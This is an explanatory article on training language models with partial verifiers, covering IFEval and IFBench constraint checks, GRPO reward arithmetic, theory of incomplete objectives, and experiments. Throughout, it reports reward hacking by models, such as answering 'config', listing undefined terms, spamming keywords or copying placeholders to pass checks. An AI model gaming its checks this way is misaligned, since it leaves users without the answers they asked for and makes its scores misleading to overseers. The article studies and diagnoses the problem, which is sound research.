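# Partial verifiers: training language models on rewards that check one part of a task

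## What a partial verifier checks and how it becomes a reward

A partial verifier is a program that scores one property of a language model's response, such as its word count or its final answer, and ignores the rest. Developers use partial verifiers to grade finished models in benchmarks and to train models, where the score becomes the reward that the model learns to increase. A model trained this way can get better at passing the check while the rest of its response gets worse. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while failing to meet the goal it stands for.

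One prompt contains a short Python function that builds a configuration class from another function's signature, a request to explain it, and a condition that no word may appear more than five times. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) printed a model's answers to this prompt from before and after a round of training that rewarded only meeting such conditions. Before training, the model explained the function fairly well in three sentences. After training, its whole answer was "config", which passed because no word appears more than five times. The earlier answer had also passed, so on this prompt the training only removed the explanation.

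The *request* is the task the user wants done, here the explanation. A *constraint* is a condition attached to the request, here the limit on repeating words. The *verifier* takes the response but not the Python function, counts the words, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The unscored remainder is the part of the task the verifier doesn't check, here whether the response explains anything.

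Researchers therefore report two numbers. *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of responses, or of constraints, that pass the program's check. *Response quality* is a grade for how well a response answers the request. The grade is usually on a scale from 1 to 10 and usually comes from an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to grade responses. The judge gave the three-sentence explanation a 7 and "config" a 1. This applies to *hard constraints*, which a program can check, and not to *soft constraints*, such as a polite tone, which need judgment.

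### Four common checks

Most partial verifiers are a few lines of code. Stripped down, the common ones look like this:

| Property | Pseudocode | A bad response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Length: 450 to 500 words | `450 <= count_words(response) <= 500` | The word "very" typed 450 times |
| Keyword: "AI" at least three times | `count(response, "AI") >= 3` | "AI AI AI" |
| Format: a list with "!?!?" for bullets | `every item starts with "!?!?"` | A list of the terms the user wanted defined, with no definitions |
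| Final answer: equal to a reference | `normalize(final_answer(response)) == normalize(reference)` | "To simplify 16/64, cancel the sixes. That leaves 1/4." |

The replies in the length and keyword rows are invented, but the bare list is real output from a model that Yoon and colleagues trained on constraints alone. A user asked what preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads are, and the model returned only those four words, each preceded by "!?!?". Before training, it had defined all four terms but failed the format check.

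A released model can also give such a reply. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the constraint that the response include exactly five numbers. It answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the constraint. The judges rated that reply 2 out of 10, and they rated the model's answer to the same request without the constraint above 9.

Answer matching differs slightly because the final answer is often most of what the user wanted. How partial a verifier is depends on the task as well as on the code. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 happens to give the right fraction, though the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Answer matching would accept the 16/64 solution. That check covers the whole task if the user needed only the number, but very little of it if the user is a student who wanted to learn how to simplify fractions.

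### IFEval and IFBench

Two benchmarks supply most of the constraints in this field. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the older one, IFEval. It has 25 constraint templates, including a word limit, a forbidden word, a fixed closing phrase, JSON output and a ban on commas. Each template has slots to fill, so "at most N words" yields many different constraints. To make the benchmark's 541 prompts, the researchers appended one to three random constraints to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

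By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* and concluded that most models had overfitted to the benchmark's 25 templates. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and human annotators checked that each request and constraint were compatible. Leading models of the time scored below 50% on IFBench.

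The new constraints are harder and often stranger. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The limit on repeated words in the "config" prompt is also an IFBench constraint. An item displayed at the Stanford AIMS Lab combines a multiple-choice question about air pollution in the countryside at night with a requirement to include ten palindromes in the answer. In a few items, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7, the constraint is almost the whole task, so very little goes unscored.

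Both benchmarks come with strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring runs the check on the response exactly as the model wrote it. That can be unfair: Zhou and colleagues give the case of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold fails, because the asterisks that mark bold type break the string match. Loose scoring tries the check on eight versions of the response. There are three possible edits (remove the bold and italic markers, drop the first line, drop the last line), and the eight versions are all the combinations of them, including no edit at all. If any version passes, the response passes:

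```
loose_pass(response) = any( strict_pass(edit(response)) for edit in eight_edits )
```

Zhou and colleagues point out that the looser rule can wrongly pass a response, such as one that exceeds a word limit until its first line is removed. When they counted a prompt as passed only if the response met all its constraints, the looser rule raised GPT-4's score from 76.9% to 79.3% and that of Google's PaLM 2 S from 43.1% to 47.0%. This loose, whole-prompt score is also a standard way to report IFBench results in 2026. Liquid AI's *ifbench latest*, for example, uses it and samples every prompt five times.

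Loose scoring allows for formatting accidents but doesn't check whether a response fulfils the request, so "config" passes under either rule. Some evaluators have added a minimum standard for the response as a whole. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes an instruction-following test in which a response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, whatever constraints it meets. That standard would catch "very" typed 450 times, but it might well let through a tidy list of four undefined terms.

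### From check to reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses a check of this kind as the training reward. The name comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained a second model to predict which responses people prefer and used its predictions as the reward. Tülu 3 replaced that reward model with a program and kept the rest of the method. A response received a reward of 10 if the program accepted it and 0 otherwise.

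Others had already done this for mathematics, and Tülu 3 extended it to instruction following. Half of its 29,946 training prompts were ordinary requests with IFEval-style constraints attached, and the other half were maths problems with known answers. For the constraint prompts, the reward depended only on whether the response met the constraint. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose modestly, from 81.1 to 82.4, and the researchers noted cases of over-optimization on these prompts.

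Pyatkin and colleagues made a method of its own out of the instruction-following half and called it IF-RLVR. They attached up to six constraints to a single request, wrote 29 new constraints for training that do not overlap with IFBench, and added up the rewards for the constraints a response met. Yoon and colleagues take the average instead. With *n* constraints on a prompt, and a verifier for each one that returns 0 or 1, the reward for a response *y* is

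```
r(y) = ( v_1(y) + v_2(y) + … + v_n(y) ) / n
```

A response that meets three of four constraints earns 0.75. The request appears nowhere in the formula.

The training algorithm uses these rewards to update the model. Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, PPO, which needs an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. Most later work on instruction following uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which doesn't need the extra model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of *G* responses, and the verifier scores each one. A response's *advantage* is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

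```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. The division also means that it doesn't matter whether the constraint rewards are summed or averaged, at least when all constraints carry equal weight, because the sum is *n* times the average and the factor *n* cancels.

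Suppose the model writes eight responses to the question about preludes and ballads. Seven define the terms properly but use ordinary bullets. One uses the required "!?!?" marks but lists the terms without defining them. The rewards are seven zeros and a one, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The bare list gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. If one of those seven had also used the right marks, it would have received the same advantage as the bare list. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that only differences in reward within a group drive the update.

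One more term in the objective pulls the other way. Before training starts, developers usually freeze a copy of the model, the *reference policy* ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that is choosing what to write). During training, a *KL penalty* charges the model for moving away from that copy:

```
objective = reward term − β · KL( current policy ‖ reference policy )
```

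Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the current model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the current model to its probability under the frozen one. The penalty is large when the current model writes responses that the frozen model would almost never give. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, and its value varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Yoon and colleagues used 0.001, and Pyatkin and colleagues used zero when they trained from raw base models. Because the penalty measures only distance from the frozen model, it protects quality only to the extent that the frozen model's answers were good and β is large enough to matter.

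### Faulty checks and incomplete checks

A *faulty* check misjudges the property it is meant to check. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used programs for matching maths answers. Some reject a correct answer because a period follows it, and one accepts 10,001 where the reference is 10,000. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in another form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers also make mistakes with units. These are flaws in the code, and better code can reduce them.

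An *incomplete* check judges its property correctly, but that property is only part of the task. Debugging the program that passed "config" wouldn't help, because it worked correctly and was never meant to check the explanation. Fixing this would require scoring the explanation some other way or relying less on the check during training.

The two are easy to confuse because in both a bad response earns a reward, which the literature calls a *false positive*. "Config" is a correct pass if judged only by the constraint, but a false positive if judged by what the user asked for. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, make the same point about mathematics, where accepting a right answer reached by flawed steps is an error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

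Experimenters can study incompleteness and faults separately by building verifiers that have only one of them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked an action. One of their verifiers scored only the word "allow" or "block" and ignored the reasons, which makes it incomplete. Another did score the reasons but randomly misread which ones the model had cited, which makes it faulty. "Partial" refers to incompleteness, so a verifier with no bugs can still be partial.

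### Why developers use them anyway

When Zhou and colleagues proposed IFEval, they objected that human graders are slow and expensive and give results that are hard to reproduce, and that a model grader's limitations affect its scores. A program that counts words gives the same result every time, on any computer. That is a strong argument for using such programs in a benchmark, and it has been influential. Yoon and colleagues note that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

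Efficient scoring matters even more in training. Yoon and colleagues' training set has 95,373 prompts, and in most runs the model went through the set four times, writing eight responses to each prompt every time. Such a run produces about three million responses to score. A program can score them with very little compute, and it needs no human labels or second large model taking up memory. A constraint template with a number in it can also generate as many new training prompts as needed.

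Developers also chose programs because they seemed hard to fool. LLM judges are easy to fool, and Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. A word counter will never count 300 words as 450, however confidently the model writes.

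## Theory: when optimizing one property damages the others

Training a model on a check that never makes a mistake can still make its answers worse. Whether it does depends mostly on which of the model's responses pass, and a small invented example shows why.

### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a request with a difficult constraint. Four answer the request properly but break the constraint, three meet the constraint but are nearly empty, and only one answers properly while meeting the constraint.

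| Kind of response | How many | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive, meets the constraint | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Empty, meets the constraint | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Substantive, breaks the constraint | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Four of the eight responses pass, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failing one gets −1. One of the five substantive answers passes and four fail, so their average advantage is −0.6. All three empty replies pass, so their average is +1. Training on this group makes substantive answers less likely, even though the reward doesn't measure substance.

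This happens because substance and compliance are negatively correlated in the sample (r ≈ −0.77). Only one of the five substantive answers passes, while all three empty replies do. Training also makes that one substantive answer more likely, but three of the four +1 rewards go to empty replies.

The usual GRPO formula, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives in full, also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a five-token reply gets a hundred times the weight of a token in a 500-token answer. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops this averaging, but dropping it wouldn't make the substantive answers' negative average positive.

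Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derived a general version of this arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of responses that have some unscored property, α the pass rate of responses with the property, β the pass rate of responses without it, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

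```
with the property:      (1 − p) · (α − β) / σ
without the property:       − p · (α − β) / σ
```

The eight responses have *p* = 5/8, α = 1/5, β = 1 and σ = 1/2, which gives −0.6 and +1 again. Only α − β can be negative here, so its sign determines whether training favours the unscored property.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, which is the rate at which a test accepts good cases minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis of random verifier errors in which training improves the true objective when the index is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. If the true objective is to give a substantive answer, the index for the eight responses is −0.8.

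In this example β is 1, because an empty reply always passes. Since α can't go above 1, the check can never reward substantive answers more than empty replies on this prompt. At best it rewards them equally, which happens when all the model's substantive answers also meet the constraint.

### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues describe the same gap with Bayes' rule. Write *x* for the request, *c* for the constraints and *y* for the response. A good response is one that is probable given both the request and the constraints, and the rule splits the logarithm of that probability into three parts:

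```
log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)
```

The compliance term, log p(c | y, x), reflects whether the response meets the constraints. The answer term, log p(y | x), reflects how likely the response would be if the user had sent the request alone. The remaining term doesn't depend on the response, so it doesn't affect how responses compare. IF-RLVR uses the verifier's score as a stand-in for the compliance term and omits the answer term.

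With an exact checker, p(c | y, x) is either 1 or 0, and the formula becomes quite intuitive. Take all the answers that someone might give to the plain request, throw out those that break the constraint, and keep the rest in their original proportions. A reward for compliance alone does the throwing out, but it doesn't preserve the proportions. (The KL penalty doesn't quite do this either. It pulls the model towards the frozen copy's answers to the whole prompt, constraint included, and those may already contain plenty of empty replies.)

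The argument assumes, above all, that likelihood tracks quality. The *p* in the formula is an ideal distribution of good answers, but the only substitute available in practice is a language model's own estimate, which measures how predictable a text is. A conventional but mediocre answer may therefore score well, while an excellent answer in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet would score very poorly, because hardly anybody would write that way unless asked to. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, a small model learned to repeat itself and its average quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

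Length causes another problem, because Bayes' rule uses the log-probability of the whole response, which drops with every additional token. Suppose a useless two-token reply has an average log-probability of −10 per token and a 100-token explanation averages −1.5. The totals are −20 and −150, so the useless reply is more probable. Yoon and colleagues use the average per token instead, which favours the explanation. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The decomposition is useful for seeing that something is missing, but it doesn't reliably show how much quality a model will lose.

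### Objectives that leave attributes out

Substance and compliance may conflict because they compete for something scarce, an explanation that neither the averages nor Bayes' rule provides. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this possibility in a general model of a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective.

The person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. All the attributes share a resource constraint, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing its own objective until it reaches the highest value the constraint allows, without regard for what the person wants.

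Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

A person may still be well off when one attribute reaches its floor, because they also gain from the attributes that went up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a further theorem about overall utility. Loosely, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the objective mentions, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute can fall very far. The first condition holds, for example, when extra amounts of an attribute become less and less valuable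 compared with the resources they use up, given some technical conditions.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system starts with 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If its objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the others. The sum of revenue and engagement has risen from 10 to 14.1, while the person's utility has fallen from 20 to 14.1.

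### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Three decades earlier, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*: how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some are easy to measure. Their leading example is the debate over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss things like curiosity and creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect these to earn the bonus.

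In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost for it. The worker dislikes risk, the measurements are noisy, and pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. If a school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and wants some of both, the best bonus rate *a* for basic skills is

```
a = ( B1 − B2 · C12 / C22 ) / ( 1 + r · σ² · ( C11 − C12² / C22 ) )
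```

*B1* and *B2* are how much the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. *C11* and *C22* describe how quickly each kind of effort gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The teacher's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the noise in the test scores (σ meant something else in the GRPO formula). The important quantity is *C12*, which measures how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as the teacher puts more effort into the other. If it is positive, work on basic skills makes work on thinking skills harder, and the school should cut the bonus, possibly to zero or below. If it is negative, each kind of teaching makes the other easier, and the school should raise the bonus.

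Holmstrom and Milgrom go further with the example of a home-remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor has one pool of attention to divide and is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The best contract then pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to focus entirely on punctuality. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how the time is split and will do what the homeowner asks.

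This result implies that the employer should sometimes ignore a good measurement, which is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that people neglect what nobody measures. The equivalent for a language model would be not training on the constraint check at all. The analogy is reasonable in one respect, since a model that has already learned to be a helpful assistant supplies some quality without a reward for it, like the contractor on a fixed wage.

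Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI training. They assume that an AI model divides a fixed amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers only some of these, and that training makes the model respond at least partly to the evaluation. They prove that the model puts no more than the ideal amount of effort into any unscored dimension, and typically less. They therefore conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of such training rather than a bug that developers can fix.

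The theorem shows that unscored dimensions end up less than ideal, not that they end up worse than before training. A model that starts out poor could improve on all of them and still fit the theorem, whereas the practical worry about partial verifiers is that training makes answers worse. The proof also requires a fixed budget, and it isn't obvious what that would be in a piece of text.

### What is scarce in a text response?

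Length is the most natural candidate for a limited resource that the checked property shares with the rest of the task. Under a strict word limit, every word used for a required keyword is unavailable for the answer. But most constraints don't cap length, and a model can usually write more if it needs to. For many of these constraints, length matters because each extra sentence is another chance to break the rule. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of breaking it, a one-sentence reply passes 98% of the time and a 40-sentence reply passes about 45% of the time (0.98 to the power of 40). The model then gains reward by writing less, even though it has room to write more.

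Yoon and colleagues report results that fit this. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on constraints alone, its average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Across the five model set-ups they tested, quality fell most on constraints about individual words, where responses also got markedly shorter.

Some tasks restrict word choice more tightly. If each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, most of the words that would best explain the subject are ruled out. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing some jobs so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest, but it is hard to divide the writing of a sentence this way because the same words have to satisfy the spelling rule and carry the meaning.

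Effort is the weakest candidate, even though the economic models depend on it. A teacher gets tired, but a standard language model does about the same computation for a careful word as for a careless one, and the IF-RLVR reward doesn't penalize effort. Wang and Huang correctly point out that all computation is finite. This limit matters more for models that reason at length before answering, since checking a constraint and thinking about the question can compete for the same limited number of tokens.

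Probability is the only resource that is always limited. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so training can't make empty replies more likely without making other responses less likely. But this trade-off is between whole responses rather than their properties, so training can still make a response that is both substantive and compliant more likely.

The omitted-attribute theorem also fits a constraint check imperfectly. It assumes an objective that always rises with more of a mentioned attribute, while a pass/fail check gives no extra reward once a response passes. Training therefore keeps pushing in that direction only while the model can still raise its pass rate. Since a judge's rating can't go below 1, the prediction of unlimited loss doesn't carry over, but the prediction that neglected attributes fall to their minimum might. "Config" got a 1, although the earlier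 explanation had already passed the same check. The model had probably learned a general habit of brevity from other prompts, where brevity did raise the pass rate.

### When neglect doesn't follow

The arguments so far assume that improving the checked property makes the rest of the response worse, but often it doesn't. Wen and colleagues developed their formula to argue that rewarding only the final answer to a maths problem also improves the reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so α is greater than β and sound reasoning gets a positive average advantage even though nothing checks it. They then compared a trained 32-billion-parameter model with its base model, using a smaller model to grade the reasoning. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning, however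 many attempts each model was given, up to 1,024.

The assumption is plausible for mathematics, although a wrong method occasionally gives the right answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. It is much less plausible for an arbitrary formatting rule, since knowing what a prelude is doesn't make anyone more likely to use "!?!?" as a bullet. A requirement of 450 to 500 words, however, rules out the answer "config" and may well go along with fuller answers. This corresponds to a negative *C12* in the teaching model, where a bonus for basic skills also helps the other kind of teaching. Wang and Huang accept that unscored dimensions can benefit in this way, but they argue that some underinvestment remains unless the correlation is perfect.

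A helpful correlation can also disappear during training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a reward tracked the true goal under ordinary human driving but stopped tracking it after optimization. The trained policy had cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Measuring α and β before training therefore isn't enough, because the model may learn kinds of response that were almost absent from the sample.

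How often the model writes the shortcut also matters, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and a verifier that accepted correct answers and any response containing a chosen phrase. They measured how common each phrase was at the start of training and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to responses containing it.

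Performance collapsed when a phrase was common and had a negative conditional advantage. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to make performance level off too early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage gradually disappeared without doing harm. In the eight-response example, if the true reward is for substance, meeting the constraint matches the case that led to collapse, because it occurs half the time and has a conditional advantage of about −0.77.

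A rare bad habit is probably more likely to spread when the reward covers only constraints. The verifier in the arithmetic experiment still rewarded correct answers, so good behaviour could displace a rare bad habit. A constraint check rewards a substantive answer only when it happens to comply. Training runs are also long. If a model gives an empty reply once in 10,000 responses, a run of three million responses, like those of Yoon and colleagues, will contain about 300 empty replies.

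The effect of those 300 depends on how hard the constraint is. An empty reply that is the only one of eight to pass gets about +2.65, as the bare list of musical terms did. If six substantive answers also pass and one response fails, the empty reply and the six answers each get only about +0.38. A rare shortcut is therefore much more dangerous on constraints that the model can't yet meet with a substantive answer.

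Finally, a partial score does no harm if it still ranks responses correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because it never gives a higher score to a worse set of rooms. A reward for only the attic is unsafe, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out if all of them together matter less than any single detail that stays in.

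A check that a program counts from 10 to 50 and prints the multiples of 7 is a fairly safe reward, because it leaves out very little of the task. A limit on repeated words in an explanation of some code is riskier, because it leaves out most of what makes the explanation good.

The safe example also relies on the robot always doing the same thing. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose actions at random with any probabilities, no two rewards are safe together unless one of them is constant. Under the reward for the attic and bedroom, for example, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Another robot cleans the whole house 45% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.9 on average but is worth 1.35, so the reward ranks the better robot lower.

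Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so strictly speaking almost any partial reward for them is hackable. This means only that, among all possible policies, some change of policy would raise the partial reward while lowering the true one. It doesn't show whether training will lead to that change, and Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative for a similar reason.

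## Training experiments that reward only constraint satisfaction

Tülu 3, the 2024 recipe that gave RLVR its name, showed an early sign of trouble. Lambert and colleagues printed five responses from a version of their model trained on verifiable constraints. Each prompt paired a different constraint with the same request: "Measure the length of the given object in cm. Pen."

| Constraint | The model's whole response |
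|---|---|
| Include the keywords "timberlike" and "unconnectedly" | "timberlike, unconnectedly" |
| Use the word "craspedodromous" 25 times | "craspedodromous" 25 times, with commas |
| Use the letter "e" 14 times | "e" 14 times, with commas |
| Write five paragraphs with a divider between them | "Paragraph 1", a divider, "Paragraph 2", and so on up to 5 |
| Avoid "loath", "aesculapius" and "cardiocentesis" | "30" |

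Lambert and colleagues judged that the model had over-optimized the reward and no longer produced meaningful content. The bare answer "30" is odd because a normal sentence would have earned the same reward, since hardly anyone would mention cardiocentesis (puncturing the heart with a needle) while describing a pen. The answer is also inaccurate, as 30 cm is about twice the length of a pen.

These are anecdotes, though. They all involve one strange request, since there was no pen to measure, and no count is given of how often the model replied like this. The run that produced them used a fairly weak KL penalty, and a run with a penalty ten times as strong gave fuller replies to four of the five prompts. Three groups have since trained models on constraint checks alone and measured the effect on the rest of the response.

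### Better at constraints, worse at ordinary requests

Pyatkin and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model just before its RLVR stage. It was already a competent assistant, having learned from example conversations and from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers took requests from Tülu 3's example conversations and added one or more constraints to each, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions. The constraints came from IFEval, with a wider range of values in the slots, and from the researchers' own set of training constraints. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt.

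They also tested the model on other benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K and MMLU. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's answers, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

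| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO, before any RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After training on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Finished Tülu 3, for comparison | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |

The model got much better at meeting constraints, including those in IFBench, which it had never trained on. Its largest gain was on IFBench's constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, a loss of more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to other benchmarks slight, which is fair for maths and general knowledge but not for AlpacaEval.

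AlpacaEval's requests don't have IFBench-style constraints attached, so the fall is hard to explain as an unavoidable result of obeying an awkward rule. The model seems to have become generally worse at answering people.

A constraint reward doesn't always cause visible damage. The finished Tülu 3 model's RLVR stage, which mixed constraint prompts with maths problems, raised its IFEval score slightly and its AlpacaEval score by a point. This run improved constraint satisfaction far less than the other run did, but the two used different algorithms and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

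Pyatkin and colleagues print one response from an over-optimized model. The prompt was a word problem about a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for each yuan it cut from the price. The user asked which price cut would maximize daily profit (the answer is 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan). The constraints required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords including "shoulder", and at least six highlighted sections.

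The model did no calculation and just repeated the keywords in bold: call, implement, physical, shoulder, interview, interview, call, implement, and so on. A minimum length rules out a one-word reply like "config", but here the model could meet it by repeating keywords.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts from before and after training. They removed the constraint from the prompt shown to the judge so that it would rate only how well the response answered the request. On both benchmarks, the judge rated the responses from before training higher. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret this as a change in priorities. If a user wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, many models will write the recipe and break the rule, whereas models trained with IF-RLVR tend to follow the rule even if the recipe suffers.

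They also report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 53.7 on IFBench after IF-RLVR, the highest score in that comparison, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval. The low score doesn't show that constraint training damaged the model, because the run started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Such a model would probably have done badly on AlpacaEval before the run too. The researchers couldn't test this because the base model had no chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking in a conversation, and the evaluation required one. They attribute the trained model's low scores on other benchmarks, such as 15.3 on GSM8K, to the lack of earlier training as an assistant.

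A fair test would compare the AlpacaEval scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the finished assistant, before and after IF-RLVR training. The training raised that model's IFBench score from 31.3 to 45.9, but the published comparison covers only its constraint scores. The score of 1.1 still shows that a model can have the highest constraint scores in a table while being close to useless for ordinary requests.

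### Counting shortcuts with trap instructions

A judge might lower its rating for reasons that have nothing to do with reward hacking. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead counted particular shortcuts, using *trap instructions*, which are prompts that make a shortcut easy to take and easy to recognize. For example, one trap is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". A program that looks only for paired brackets would accept either a real title or `<<title>>` copied from the prompt.

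The traps cover four kinds of shortcut that the researchers had seen models take:

- copying a placeholder, such as `<<title>>` or `[name]`, instead of replacing it
- filling a list with dummy entries
- repeating a character or word to reach a required count, as in "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

Tülu 3's 25 repetitions of "craspedodromous" and its five empty paragraphs would fit the last two. Each trap has its own list of patterns that give the shortcut away, and a program compares the response with that list. The hack rate is then

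```
hack rate = traps where the response matches at least one pattern / all traps
```

A response that matches two patterns counts once, so 50 caught responses on 200 traps would give a rate of 0.25. The traps are excluded from training because the model might otherwise learn to avoid the listed patterns while finding other ways to cheat.

For the main test of the hack rate, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,625 prompts. Their full reward requires a response to pass three checks: programs check hard constraints, a language model checks soft constraints, and a language model checks whether the response does what the user wanted. To find out what each check contributes, they repeated the training with some checks removed, including one run that used only the programs.

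In the program-only run, the hack rate peaked at 0.657, meaning the model took a listed shortcut on about two thirds of the traps. Also having a language model check the soft constraints lowered the rate only slightly. This makes sense because a response can satisfy a soft constraint, such as being polite, without answering anything.

Guo and colleagues report that removing the check on the user's intent led to high hack rates, yet the model scored 90.0% on IFEval, above the 86.5% they list for GPT-4o. The hacking was therefore not visible in the constraint scores.

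The researchers designed the traps to encourage cheating, so the 0.657 does not estimate how often such a model would cheat on everyday prompts. It is also the highest value reached during training, not the final one. But the count misses any shortcut that isn't on the lists, such as "Config", which copies no placeholder, fills no list and repeats nothing.

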